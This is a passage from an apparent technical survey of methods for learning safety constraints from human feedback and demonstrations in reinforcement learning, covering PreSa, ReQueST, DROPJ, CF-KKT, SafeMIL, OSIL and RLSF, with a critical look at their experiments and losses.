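The PreSa paper tests label noise on four BulletGym tasks by randomly flipping up to 30% of the safety labels. The table shows the resulting costs.

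| Task | PreSa, 0% | PreSa, 10% | PreSa, 30% | Binary Alignment, 0% | Binary Alignment, 10% | Binary Alignment, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 0.37 | 1.49 | 4.79 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| BallCircle | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DroneRun | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| DroneCircle | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

PreSa stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks when 10% of labels were flipped, but at 30% it exceeded the limit on two. Binary Alignment exceeded it on only one task at 30%, and its cost was lower than PreSa's on both ball tasks. These safety results contradict the researchers' claim that PreSa consistently outperforms the alternatives under this noise, although PreSa did earn more reward on three of the four tasks.

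However, Binary Alignment did better on two tasks when a tenth of the labels were wrong. Its cost on BallRun fell from 4.79 to 0.04, and its reward on DroneCircle rose from −0.23 to 0.51. Random errors should not make labels so much more useful. The researchers offer no explanation, but the runs with clean labels may have used poor settings. If so, the benchmark averages, which include those runs, understate how well a merged label can work.

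The best evidence for keeping the two kinds of answer separate comes from flipping the reward preferences instead. With 30% of preferences wrong, PreSa stayed well within the limit on all four tasks, with a highest cost of 0.40, but its reward fell, for example from 0.54 to 0.18 on DroneCircle. Binary Alignment became less safe with only 10% of preferences wrong. Its cost rose from 0.24 to 3.21 on BallCircle and from 0.17 to 1.52 on DroneRun, because each wrong preference can turn a good label into a bad one or the reverse.

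All of these errors were random, so the results do not cover raters whose dislike of slow driving affects their safety labels.

### A test with human judgements

In SIM, trajectory classification and Binary Alignment, software combined reward and safety by a rule. PreSa also reports an experiment in which people combined the two themselves. The tasks were to cross an intersection and to make a U-turn in a driving simulator, each as fast as possible and without a collision.

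For each pair of recorded segments, a rater gave a preference about task completion, a safety label for each segment and a general preference that took both into account. The researchers collected each type of feedback in a separate session and shuffled the segments to minimize the influence of one answer on the next. PreSa learned from the task preferences and safety labels, while a comparison policy learned from the general preferences alone, through contrastive preference learning. People then watched the trained policies drive without knowing which method had produced each one.

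They judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, against 77% for the policy trained on general preferences and 63% for the Safe RLHF variant. They also rated PreSa highest for completing the task. The order was the same on both roads.

Each method was tested on 10 drives from each of three training runs per task. That is 30 drives per task and 60 in total, so the difference between 85% and 77% is about five drives. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in four. The true uncertainty is greater because drives from the same training run resemble each other. The gap between PreSa and the Safe RLHF variant is harder to explain by chance.

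The evaluators may also have been more willing to call a drive safe when it completed the task well, which would favour PreSa. PreSa learned from three answers about each pair of segments, while the policy trained on general preferences had one, so some or all of PreSa's advantage could come from the extra feedback.

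## Asking people why: ReQueST and preferences with justifications

SIM, trajectory classification and PreSa all learn from behaviour that an agent or a person has carried out. Raters can't label a scrape until a car has scraped a barrier, and an agent that learns by trial and error has to cause a scrape before it can learn from one. Researchers can avoid this with a learned simulator, a neural network trained to predict what will happen next in an environment. They show people behaviour that exists only in the network's predictions.

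Two systems combine a learned simulator with more detailed questions. In ReQueST (2019), people label every step. In DROPJ (July 2026), they say whether safety was the reason for a preference.

### ReQueST: three labels for each step

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained their simulator on recorded runs, mostly of agents acting at random. A user then labels each simulated step "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". In the video game Car Racing, reaching a new patch of road is good, leaving the road is unsafe, and staying on road already covered is neutral. A slow car therefore gets neutral labels, while a car on the grass gets unsafe ones. The label falls on the step where the harm occurs, which largely removes the credit assignment problem.

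A classifier learns to predict the labels, and its probabilities determine the reward:

reward = p(good) × R_good + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe + p(neutral) × R_neutral

The researchers set the three constants by hand. They chose 1, −10 and 0 for a simple navigation task, and 10, −1 and 0 for Car Racing, where they wanted to avoid an overly cautious driver. With the navigation constants, a step that will turn out either good or unsafe has a higher expected reward than a neutral step only if its chance of being good is above about 91%. With the Car Racing constants, the threshold is about 9%. The labels distinguish unsafe behaviour from poor performance, but the reward combines the two into a single number with fixed weights. An engineer could instead treat p(unsafe) as a cost and set a limit on it.

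Each step also gets only one label, so a step in which the car reaches new road while scraping a barrier has to be labelled either good or unsafe.

ReQueST designs the clips it shows. It searches for a simulated trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ × log p(τ), where p(τ) is how plausible the simulator finds the trajectory, λ is the weight on plausibility, and J is one of four measures:

- disagreement among several copies of the classifier;
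- high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the classifier mistakes for good;
- low predicted reward, which produces more examples of danger;
- difference from the clips already labelled.

In the experiments, a simulated user labelled the data without errors. In the navigation task, the agent started far from a trap during training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's classifier recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Comparison methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The test suited ReQueST because its queries could place the agent anywhere on the map. When the starting point was the same in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

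The Car Racing result is more informative, because the training and test conditions were alike and the agent trained with ReQueST still drove better. Leaving out the low-reward clips hurt its performance more than leaving out any other kind, because the data otherwise contained few unsafe steps.

### A test with human labellers

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena through a first-person camera and had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Feedback on simulated clips took another 10 person-hours.

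The contractors drew a curve for each clip that scored every moment between −10 and 10. The score was 0 when no apple was in view and rose to 10 beside an apple. If the agent came too close to the edge, the score had to drop straight to −10, even with an apple nearby. The instructions ruled out scores between 0 and −10, so aimless wandering and danger could not receive similar scores. However, contractors had to draw 0 when a clip was too blurred to judge, so a fall hidden by blur would count as harmless.

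A programmer again partly decided how much danger counted against success. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and added a bonus of 100 for each apple eaten. The agent planned 100 steps ahead, with later steps counting slightly less, so the largest possible penalty for danger was about 63. An apple eaten within the first 40 steps was worth more than that.

ReQueST still caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, which needed over 900 falls even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Its agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

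The researchers then removed every exploratory run that contained a safety violation and repeated the process, including the human feedback. The finished agent's safety did not change significantly, so near misses were enough to teach it where the danger was. But some dangers come without near misses. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe situation can become unsafe almost instantly.

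With ReQueST's original three labels, the agent ate barely one apple per run. The problem was with the "good" label, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the result is little evidence against a separate "unsafe" label.

### How a justification enters the loss

In *How to Train Your Agent*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) attached reasons to preferences in a small grid world. The user compared two possible moves and added a warning if either was deadly. In simulation, the warnings reduced the average number of deaths during training from 0.07 to 0.04.

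*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to video clips with a method called DROPJ. A person plays Car Racing inside a learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Software then samples pairs of 20-step clips from the recordings. A rater says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are safe, which is better.

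A justification is therefore a choice from a fixed list, in this case "safety" or "any other reason". The rater doesn't write an explanation. The answers determine a number, μ, that expresses how strongly the first clip should win. Applied to the earlier example of four drives, the rule gives:

| First drive | Second drive | Rater's answers | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and clean | Fast with a scrape | Only the first is safe | 1 |
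| Fast and clean | Slow and clean | Both safe, first is better | 0.75 |
| Fast with a scrape | Slow with a scrape | Both unsafe | 0.5 |

Two safe drives that the rater finds equally good also get 0.5. This number, μ, replaces the usual 0 or 1 in the cross-entropy loss. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the Bradley-Terry probability that the first clip wins equals μ. If μ is 0.75 because the first clip shows better driving, the best gap between the two scores is about 1.1, since σ(1.1) is about 0.75. If μ is 1 because only the first clip is safe, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

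The questions separate danger from poor performance, but the model trained on the answers learns only one score, with no separate cost or cost threshold. A tie (μ = 0.5) can come from two good drives or two dangerous ones. Two unsafe clips always tie, so the model cannot learn from such a pair that a light scrape is better than a crash. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) keep safety separate in PreSa by giving safety labels their own part of the loss. DROPJ's raters also judge the safety of each clip, so their answers could train a separate cost model.

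Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that justifications make the reward model prioritise safety. Their proof shows only that when the model rates two clips equally, a safety answer has twice as much influence on its prediction as a performance answer. Many performance answers could still together outweigh a few safety answers, and the proof does not cover how the agent will drive.

### The gain over preferences alone

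One person gave the main set of answers, on 500 pairs of clips. In the comparison without justifications, the rater also preferred clips on the road to clips on the grass, with a μ of 1. DROPJ therefore keeps μ at 1 for safety comparisons and only lowers it for performance preferences, from 1 to 0.75.

An earlier version of the work, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues' *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, has a table of results for several weights. Safety preferences have a weight of 1 throughout.

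| Weight of performance preferences | Return | Steps on grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (preferences alone) | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 (DROPJ's usual setting) | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 1,986 | 0.2% |

Justifications eliminated driving on the grass but reduced the return by 13%. The difference in safety is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test compares 10 drives by one trained model with 10 by another, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. A second person's answers led to almost the same result, with a return of 2,086 and no steps on grass. The gain might be larger relative to raters who excuse a trip onto the grass when the car is fast, since the rater in this comparison already put safety first.

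The advantage is less clear on a harder track. The researchers added potholes and then other cars, ranked the possible reasons by severity, and let the most serious one determine μ. With potholes alone, reducing the performance weight to 0.75 improved both safety and return. Once other cars were added, the same change reduced collisions with them, but the agent drove on grass and into potholes more often.

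The researchers' explanation is that some performance preferences were also about safety. Raters disliked clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, but if the clip ended before a collision, their dislike counted as "any other reason". Weakening those preferences therefore also reduced useful evidence of danger.

### Effort and information

The table compares how long each kind of answer took in Car Racing. All three methods used clips from a person playing in the simulator. The last column shows the feedback time used for each method's best model.

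| Feedback | Seconds per query | Possible labels | Queries | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, unsafe or neutral, for one step | 1.7 | 3 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Preference, with ties allowed | 7.4 | 3 | 500 | 62 |
| Preference with justification | 7.9 | 5 | 500 | 66 |

Asking for a justification added about half a second, or 7%, to the time per query. If every label were equally common, the justification would raise the information per query from 1.6 bits to 2.3. The raw answers could carry 2.6 bits, but DROPJ gives "both unsafe" and "equally good" the same label.

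By this measure, labelling single steps gives nearly 1 bit per second, against 0.3 for justified preferences, but most of the labels add little because neighbouring steps usually get the same one. After 20 minutes of feedback, all the preference methods earned considerably more reward than the method that used step labels.

ReQueST also involved a long wait, because it needed more than three minutes of computing to design each 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model. Playing in the simulator for five minutes replaced those four hours of computing.

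The researchers trained the simulator on 600 episodes they recorded in the original game, and they still had to drive unsafely on purpose in some of them. The simulator's faults also wasted labellers' time. Two labellers both skipped 172 of 600 pairs, for reasons that included garbled images and ambiguous driving.

### When the stated reason is wrong

The effect of a wrong reason depends on which mistake the rater makes. Suppose a rater compares the slow clean drive with the fast scraped one. The correct μ is 1, in favour of the slow drive.

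| Rater's mistake | Resulting answers | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the slow drive unsafe | Both unsafe | 0.5 |
| Misses the scrape | Both safe, fast drive is better | 0.25 |
| Makes both mistakes | Only the fast drive is safe | 0 |

Missing the scrape does less damage than it would with preferences alone, where choosing the fast drive would give a μ of 0. But if a rater is too impressed by speed to notice the scrape and also dislikes slow driving enough to call it unsafe, the model is trained on the exact reverse of the correct label.

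When Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ lost some return but stayed almost entirely off the grass, while the methods without justifications became much worse. Errors in pairs with an unsafe clip were far more harmful. DROPJ was somewhat resistant to error rates up to 10% but broke down above 15%, well short of the 50% that an ideal learner with unlimited data could tolerate.

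Real disagreement was lower in this game. Excluding skipped pairs, the two labellers differed on 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs without one. But grass is easy to see, and raters may well differ more over hazards that require judgement.

The researchers also tried an automatic check. Several reward models learn from an initial set of correct answers, and the software prompts the rater to reconsider any answer that differs too much from their predictions. In a preliminary test, the check caught obvious mistakes. It would not help with a rater who consistently calls slow driving unsafe, because the initial answers would contain the same error.

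Reasons given in ordinary language could capture more distinctions than a fixed list of reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use a language model to turn a reason such as "avoids collisions" into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. Training then encourages the reward model to attribute the preference to differences along that direction. In their example, a rater always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, and the stated reason shows that size matters and colour doesn't. The method improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times when such correlations between features no longer held.

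The reasons "avoids collisions" and "completes the task faster" get different directions, although both contribute to a single reward. If a rater says they preferred a drive because it avoided collisions, when they actually preferred it for its speed, the model may learn to treat speed as a sign of collision avoidance and repeat that mistake in other tasks where the same reason appears.

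## Inferring constraints from demonstrations of uncertain quality

People also reveal what they consider safe by how they act. If a skilled driver regularly takes a detour around a junction, a learner could infer without asking that the junction may be closed or dangerous. But the driver may just not know the area well. A demonstration doesn't show the reason behind it, so the learner has to assume something about how well the demonstrator was doing the task.

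### What a detour reveals

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the learner is given the quantity the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as the length of the route. They call this quantity "cost", but "effort" is clearer because it measures how much effort the task takes, not how dangerous it is. The learner is also given a model of how the robot moves and the required start and end of each route. It has to infer which places are forbidden.

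Suppose an expert always takes the easiest permitted route, and that this route has an effort of 12. If the robot could physically have followed a route with an effort of 11, that route must pass through somewhere forbidden, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The learner therefore obtains examples of unsafe routes that nobody has driven or labelled.

The method samples many such easier routes at random. It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. A solver looks for a map that satisfies two conditions:

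for each demonstrated route: sum of O(z) over its cells = 0

for each easier route: sum of O(z) over its cells ≥ 1

The second condition is weak because it requires only one forbidden cell along the route. If an easier route crosses five cells of unknown status, the condition rules out only the 1 in 32 possible maps in which all five are safe. Chou and colleagues avoid this credit assignment problem by changing only a short stretch of the demonstrated route. If the new route differs from the safe one in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden, and the comparison rules out up to half of the possible maps.

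In a test on a grid of 25 cells, four demonstrations left 256 possible maps when the solver used only the safe routes. Adding the inferred unsafe routes reduced the number to three. More demonstrations could not have told those three apart, because no task had an easier route through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

In general, the method can be certain only about the outer edge of a forbidden region. When effort is measured as distance, it also learns nothing from a demonstrator who drives in a straight line, because no shorter route exists. The map has only two values, so a cell where the car would scrape a barrier gets the same value as one where it would go off a cliff.

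Chou and colleagues require a known effort function because a learner that has to infer both the effort and the constraint can't tell whether the demonstrator made a movement to avoid a penalty or to do the task better. The same ambiguity affects every method in this area. For example, if a driver takes a longer road because it is scenic, a learner that counts only distance would conclude that the motorway is forbidden.

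### When the expert is not optimal

Now suppose that the driver took the route with an effort of 12 out of habit, even though a safe route with an effort of 10 exists. The learner wrongly infers that the lower-effort route contains a forbidden cell. It treats poor performance as evidence of danger, as a rater does when calling slow driving unsafe, and a robot that uses the resulting map will be needlessly cautious.

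The repair is to assume a limit on how bad the demonstrator can be. Let δ be the largest fraction by which a demonstration exceeds the best safe effort. Then:

best safe effort ≥ demonstrated effort / (1 + δ)

If the demonstrated route has an effort of 12 and δ is 20%, the best safe route has an effort of at least 10, so any route below 10 must be unsafe. A route between 10 and 12 may be unsafe, or it may be a safe route that the demonstrator missed.

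One option is to discard the doubtful routes, but this leaves little to learn from if δ is large. With a δ of 50%, only routes below 8 would count. Chou and colleagues instead give each doubtful route a probability p of being unsafe. Each cell then has a probability rather than a 0 or 1, and the second condition becomes:

sum of the cells' probabilities ≥ p

If p is 0.5 and the route crosses five unknown cells, the condition holds when each cell has a probability of 0.1. So a doubtful route slightly raises the probability that each of many cells is unsafe, and data from other routes is needed to identify which ones are.

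This method was tested on people steering a simulated car around an obstacle and between trees. Routes that took less than 90% of the demonstrated effort were treated as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of being unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. If a demonstration took 12 units of effort, for example, the probability would be 1 for a route that took 10.8 and 0.5 for one that took 11.4. The map recovered from these drives had the largest error of any in the paper.

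The researchers chose the 90% figure and the straight line themselves. If they had been too optimistic about the drivers, some safe routes would have gone into the "surely unsafe" group. A better demonstration can correct this mistake, because when someone drives safely through a suspected cell, the method drops the inferred route that conflicts with that demonstration. The method can't correct a mistake that all the demonstrators share, such as keeping far away from a harmless kerb.

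### Learning without unsafe data

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) extends the idea to walking and running robots, for which a grid of cells would be far too large. The method, CF-KKT, trains a neural network c(s, a) that should be positive when action a in state s is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. A second network learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. The reward is known, and the experts are assumed to be safe and optimal.

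The first part of the loss uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Imagine a driver who earns more by going faster but holds the car at exactly 50. Since a little more speed would increase the reward, a constraint must be pushing back. Leaving out the terms for the robot's movement, the conditions are:

slope of reward = λ × slope of c

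λ × c = 0

λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The second line means that the constraint can affect the expert's behaviour only where the expert is exactly at the limit. CF-KKT penalises the network for violating either condition on the demonstrations and for classifying a demonstrated step as unsafe. It also penalises values of c far below zero, which keeps the learned limit close to what the experts did.

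The second part of the loss uses the easier routes again in a new form. The software takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions and predicts what would have happened. It then adds up the predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. If the altered version's total is higher than the expert's, the software treats that version as unsafe and trains the network to give its 24 steps an average value above a fixed margin.

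Zhang and colleagues prove that such an altered version must break the constraint at some step if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. Neither condition holds in practice, but at least 92% of the selected versions violated the true constraints when they checked. Averaging over all 24 steps is cruder, because the loss raises the values of safe steps as well as unsafe ones. In one task, a two-legged cheetah that must not run too far backwards, none of the first steps was unsafe, whereas 83% of the last steps were.

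Both parts of the loss are necessary. When the network was trained only on altered versions, it rejected every recorded step in all five robot tasks. It was too permissive in four of them when trained with only the KKT part.

In four simulated mazes, the region that CF-KKT marked as forbidden had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true forbidden region, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data, scored 0.43 even though it had extra runs that could include violations. Robots that planned their routes with CF-KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for robots that used ICSDICE's maps.

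The table shows the number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step run on the robot tasks, averaged over ten training runs. In the last column, a network trained to predict the reward replaces the true reward function.

| Task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant with limited joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper with a limited foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
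| Cheetah with a position limit | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%. The smallest reduction, on the cheetah, could easily be due to chance, because the training runs varied so much. Two of the tasks also suit the method unusually well. Their reward increases with speed and their constraint limits speed, so almost any behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's violates the constraint.

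The last column shows how much CF-KKT's results depend on knowing the reward. With a learned reward, it did worse than ICSDICE on two tasks. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by also training the reward network to match the gradients of the true reward, but an engineer who has those gradients has little need to learn the reward.

"Without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. The researchers trained the final policies on the benchmark's 200,000 recorded steps of mixed quality, using the learned constraint to filter out those that looked unsafe.

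The researchers did not systematically vary the quality of the experts, but one result suggests how it would affect the learned constraint. In a simpler experiment, the learner knew that the constraint was a minimum position and only had to find its value, which was −3. From one demonstration, it estimated −2.98 for the cheetah but −2.05 for the ant. The researchers link the larger error to the ant's demonstration, which fitted the conditions for an optimal solution less well. The error again made the constraint too strict, ruling out some safe positions.

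### SafeMIL: a few bad runs and many unlabelled ones

An expert's reward function is often unknown, and recorded drives come from all kinds of drivers. SafeMIL (Burnwal et al., AAAI 2026) needs neither a reward function nor experts. It starts with a small set of runs labelled as violating the constraint and a much larger unlabelled set of safe and unsafe runs. It then copies the runs that look least like the violating ones.

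The assumption about reward is now an assumption about the data, that the violating runs and the safe runs in the unlabelled set are all good at the task. In the example of four drives, the violating set would contain only fast drives with a scrape, and the unlabelled set would contain fast drives with and without one. Speed is the same in both sets, so only the scrape can explain why someone picked out the violating drives. If slow drives were common in one set and rare in the other, speed could explain the choice equally well.

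SafeMIL takes its name from multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of items. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. This seems well suited to safety labels, because a run is a bag of steps and, with a cost limit of zero, it is unsafe if any step is.

But SafeMIL uses the idea differently. Its bags contain whole runs, or short pieces of them, and a positive item is a safe run. A bag drawn from the violating set is negative, because every run in it is bad. A bag of K runs from the unlabelled set is positive if it contains at least one safe run. If a share α of the unlabelled runs is safe, the probability of this is:

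1 − (1 − α)^K

When only 10% of the runs are safe, a bag of eight contains at least one safe run 57% of the time, and a bag of 128 almost always does.

A cost model gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag is the average total cost of its runs. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model to make violating bags score higher than unlabelled ones:

loss = −log σ(score of violating bag − score of unlabelled bag)

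Burnwal and colleagues argue that one safe run is enough to give the unlabelled bag the lower score. This is true only if all violating runs have nearly the same cost. A single safe run in a bag of 128 lowers the average by less than 1%, and ordinary differences between violating runs could easily cancel that. Large bags probably help instead because averages over many runs vary less, so if the unlabelled set is safer overall, a large sample from it will nearly always look safer.

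The same averaging lets SafeMIL train on pieces of only five or ten steps. Many pieces of a violating run are harmless, so labelling them all as violating is often wrong. But harmless pieces appear in both sets, while dangerous ones are more common in the violating set, so over many comparisons SafeMIL should learn to assign higher costs to the dangerous pieces. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the unlabelled runs, with each run weighted by exp(−C/β), where C is its predicted total cost and β is a constant. The experiments set β to 0.5, so a run with a predicted cost of 1 counts about 14% as much as a run with a predicted cost of 0.

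Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks, each with 50 violating runs and 200 unlabelled ones. Every run reached more than half of the maximum reward. The table shows how much each policy's cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true reward and cost, so lower is better. T-REX learns a score that ranks unlabelled runs above violating ones, and SafeDICE estimates the safe behaviour in the unlabelled set.

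| Task | Plain imitation | T-REX | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Point Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| Point Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Point Button | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest method on the three tasks with speed limits, and its policies earned 87% to 99% of the reference reward on them. On Point Circle, T-REX was much safer than SafeMIL. On Point Button, SafeMIL had the highest safety cost of any method, although every method had a lower cost than the reference.

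The paper's headline figure, a median performance 3.7 times better than the best alternative, is the median of six ratios that range from 0.12 to 29.88. The costs are differences from a reference, so a policy that nearly matches the reference can have a very large ratio, as on the Ant task. The table is therefore a better guide.

Larger bags led to safer policies on Swimmer. On Point Goal, bags of one (an ordinary comparison between two pieces of behaviour) or eight led to policies that were, if anything, slightly safer than those from larger bags.

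### OSIL: adding a cost to imitation

The same group's next method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), uses the same Bradley-Terry loss but compares single five-step pieces instead of bags, one from a violating run and one from the unlabelled set. It adds a contrastive loss, which teaches the network to represent steps from the same piece similarly. Removing the contrastive loss made the policies less safe on every task except Swimmer.

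OSIL also changes how the policy learns. SafeMIL can only give more weight to some recorded runs than to others, whereas OSIL balances imitation against predicted danger:

minimise: imitation error + α × predicted future cost

Here the weight α rises when the policy's actions look more dangerous than the recorded ones and falls when they look safer. This resembles the Lagrangian method, but it compares the policy with the recorded behaviour rather than with a cost threshold, so an engineer can't set a particular cost limit.

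OSIL imitates recorded behaviour instead of maximising a known reward. The OSIL paper proves that a policy close to the recorded behaviour can't earn much less than that behaviour did. This is useful only if the recorded behaviour earned a lot, and the paper names the need for many high-reward unlabelled runs as a key limitation. OSIL therefore needs high reward in the unlabelled runs, so that they are worth copying, and also in the violating runs, so that it can tell unsafe behaviour from low-reward behaviour.

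Burnwal and colleagues report that, on the same six tasks but with unlabelled runs that covered the whole range of costs, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best alternative. When they reduced the number of violating runs on Point Circle from 50 to as few as five, all the methods became less safe, but OSIL remained the safest.

A further test replaced OSIL's learned cost with the true one. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. On Point Goal and Point Button, the learned cost also produced safe policies, but they earned less reward than policies trained on the true cost. The violating runs had a higher average reward than the unlabelled ones on all six tasks, which may explain the gap, since a cost model trained on such data may learn to treat some effective behaviour as dangerous.

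### When the violating runs are also poor

The researchers then tested OSIL and its competitors on Point Circle and Point Goal, using violating runs that had low rewards. None of the methods learned a safe policy. The agents still earned high rewards, because most of the unlabelled runs did, but they also copied the unsafe behaviour.

The four drives show how this can happen. If every violating example is a slow drive with a scrape, the fast drive with a scrape appears only in the unlabelled set. Training lowers the cost of whatever is common in that set, including this drive, so the policy copies it. The model could avoid this only by treating a scrape at high speed as the same kind of event as a scrape at low speed, and the loss does not reward it for doing so.

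Burnwal and colleagues give a related explanation. An agent can earn a low reward by standing still, going in circles or heading in any wrong direction, and 50 examples can't cover all of these as well as the dangers. However, their test also included low-reward runs in the unlabelled set. The result does not show which of the two changes caused the harm, or whether a larger violating set would have prevented it.

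The condition may be hard to meet outside a benchmark. Burnwal and colleagues suggest that data on unsafe runs often accumulates without deliberate collection, as with vehicle accidents and drivers who run red lights. A driver who runs a red light usually arrives early, which meets the condition. An accident usually ends the journey, so the run is unsafe and also fails. In *SafeCasa*, about half of the unsafe runs also failed.

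Labelling errors can break the condition too. On Point Circle, the researchers replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the violating runs with random runs from the unlabelled set. OSIL performed worse as the errors increased, but it still beat the alternatives with 20% of the violating runs replaced. These false examples had high rewards like the real ones, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when a rater adds slow, safe drives to the violating set. Those drives would differ from the unlabelled ones mainly in being slow, so the cost model would learn to treat slowness as dangerous.

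An engineer could keep such drives out by accepting only violating runs that also did the task well. In the experiments, the benchmark's true reward and cost made this selection easy. Without them, someone has to judge each candidate run for both safety and performance, as PreSa's raters do. The advantage over PreSa is that 50 violating runs may be enough, and nobody has to label the rest.

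## RLSF: one label for a whole stretch of behaviour

SafeMIL and OSIL learn from previously collected runs, and both need violating runs that did the task well. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) avoids this requirement by letting the agent practise and having an evaluator judge its runs. Chirra and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in December 2024, and papers from 2026 still use it as a baseline. The evaluator judges only safety, so in the example of four drives it labels both clean drives "safe" and both scraped drives "unsafe", whatever their speed.

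Engineers who use RLSF must already know the reward function and the cost threshold. The unknown part is the cost function, which gives every step a cost of 0 or 1. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent carries out a batch of runs with its current policy.
2. The software picks out the runs that contain unfamiliar states.
3. An evaluator watches each of these runs in full and then labels it segment by segment.
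4. A cost model learns from all the labels so far to predict whether a single step is safe.
5. The agent updates its policy with a Lagrangian method, using the predicted costs.

A segment can be anything from one step to the whole run. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prefer this rule to counting the unsafe steps or relying on the evaluator's overall impression, because they expect people to apply it more consistently.

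### Why the obvious loss fails

Let p_t be the cost model's probability that step t is safe. A segment is safe only if all k of its steps are, so the model's probability for the segment is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

With y equal to 1 for a "safe" label and 0 for an "unsafe" one, the usual cross-entropy loss is:

likelihood loss = −[y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

Multiplying so many probabilities can make P small even when each one is close to 1. If the model gives each of 1,000 steps a 0.999 probability of being safe, P is only 0.37, so the model predicts that the run is probably unsafe. At 0.99 per step, P is about 0.00004. An untrained network starts near 0.5 per step, which makes P about 10⁻³⁰¹.

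At that point the two labels have very different effects. A "safe" label on the run produces a loss of 1,000 × 0.69, or about 693, and training pushes the prediction for every step strongly towards "safe". An "unsafe" label produces almost no loss, because the model already predicts it with near certainty. The model hasn't identified the dangerous step, and nothing in the loss trains it to do so. When Chirra and colleagues trained on whole runs with this loss, the gradients, which determine the size and direction of each update, were very large and then quickly vanished or exploded.

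The problem is not insurmountable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, fit labels for whole runs directly, using a different kind of network.

### Copying the label to every step

RLSF changes one term. For an unsafe segment, the likelihood loss uses 1 − P, the probability that at least one step is unsafe. RLSF replaces it with the probability that every step is unsafe:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

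For a segment of two steps with safe probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the original term is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and the replacement is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The replacement looks like a poor approximation, but taking its logarithm turns the product into a sum:

surrogate loss = −[y × Σ log p_t + (1 − y) × Σ log(1 − p_t)]

The surrogate loss has a separate term for each step, so minimizing it is the same as copying the segment's label to all of its steps and training an ordinary classifier on individual steps. For segments with only one step, the surrogate and likelihood losses are identical.

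Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss. This holds because the probability that every step is unsafe can't exceed the probability that at least one is. A low surrogate loss therefore guarantees a low likelihood loss.

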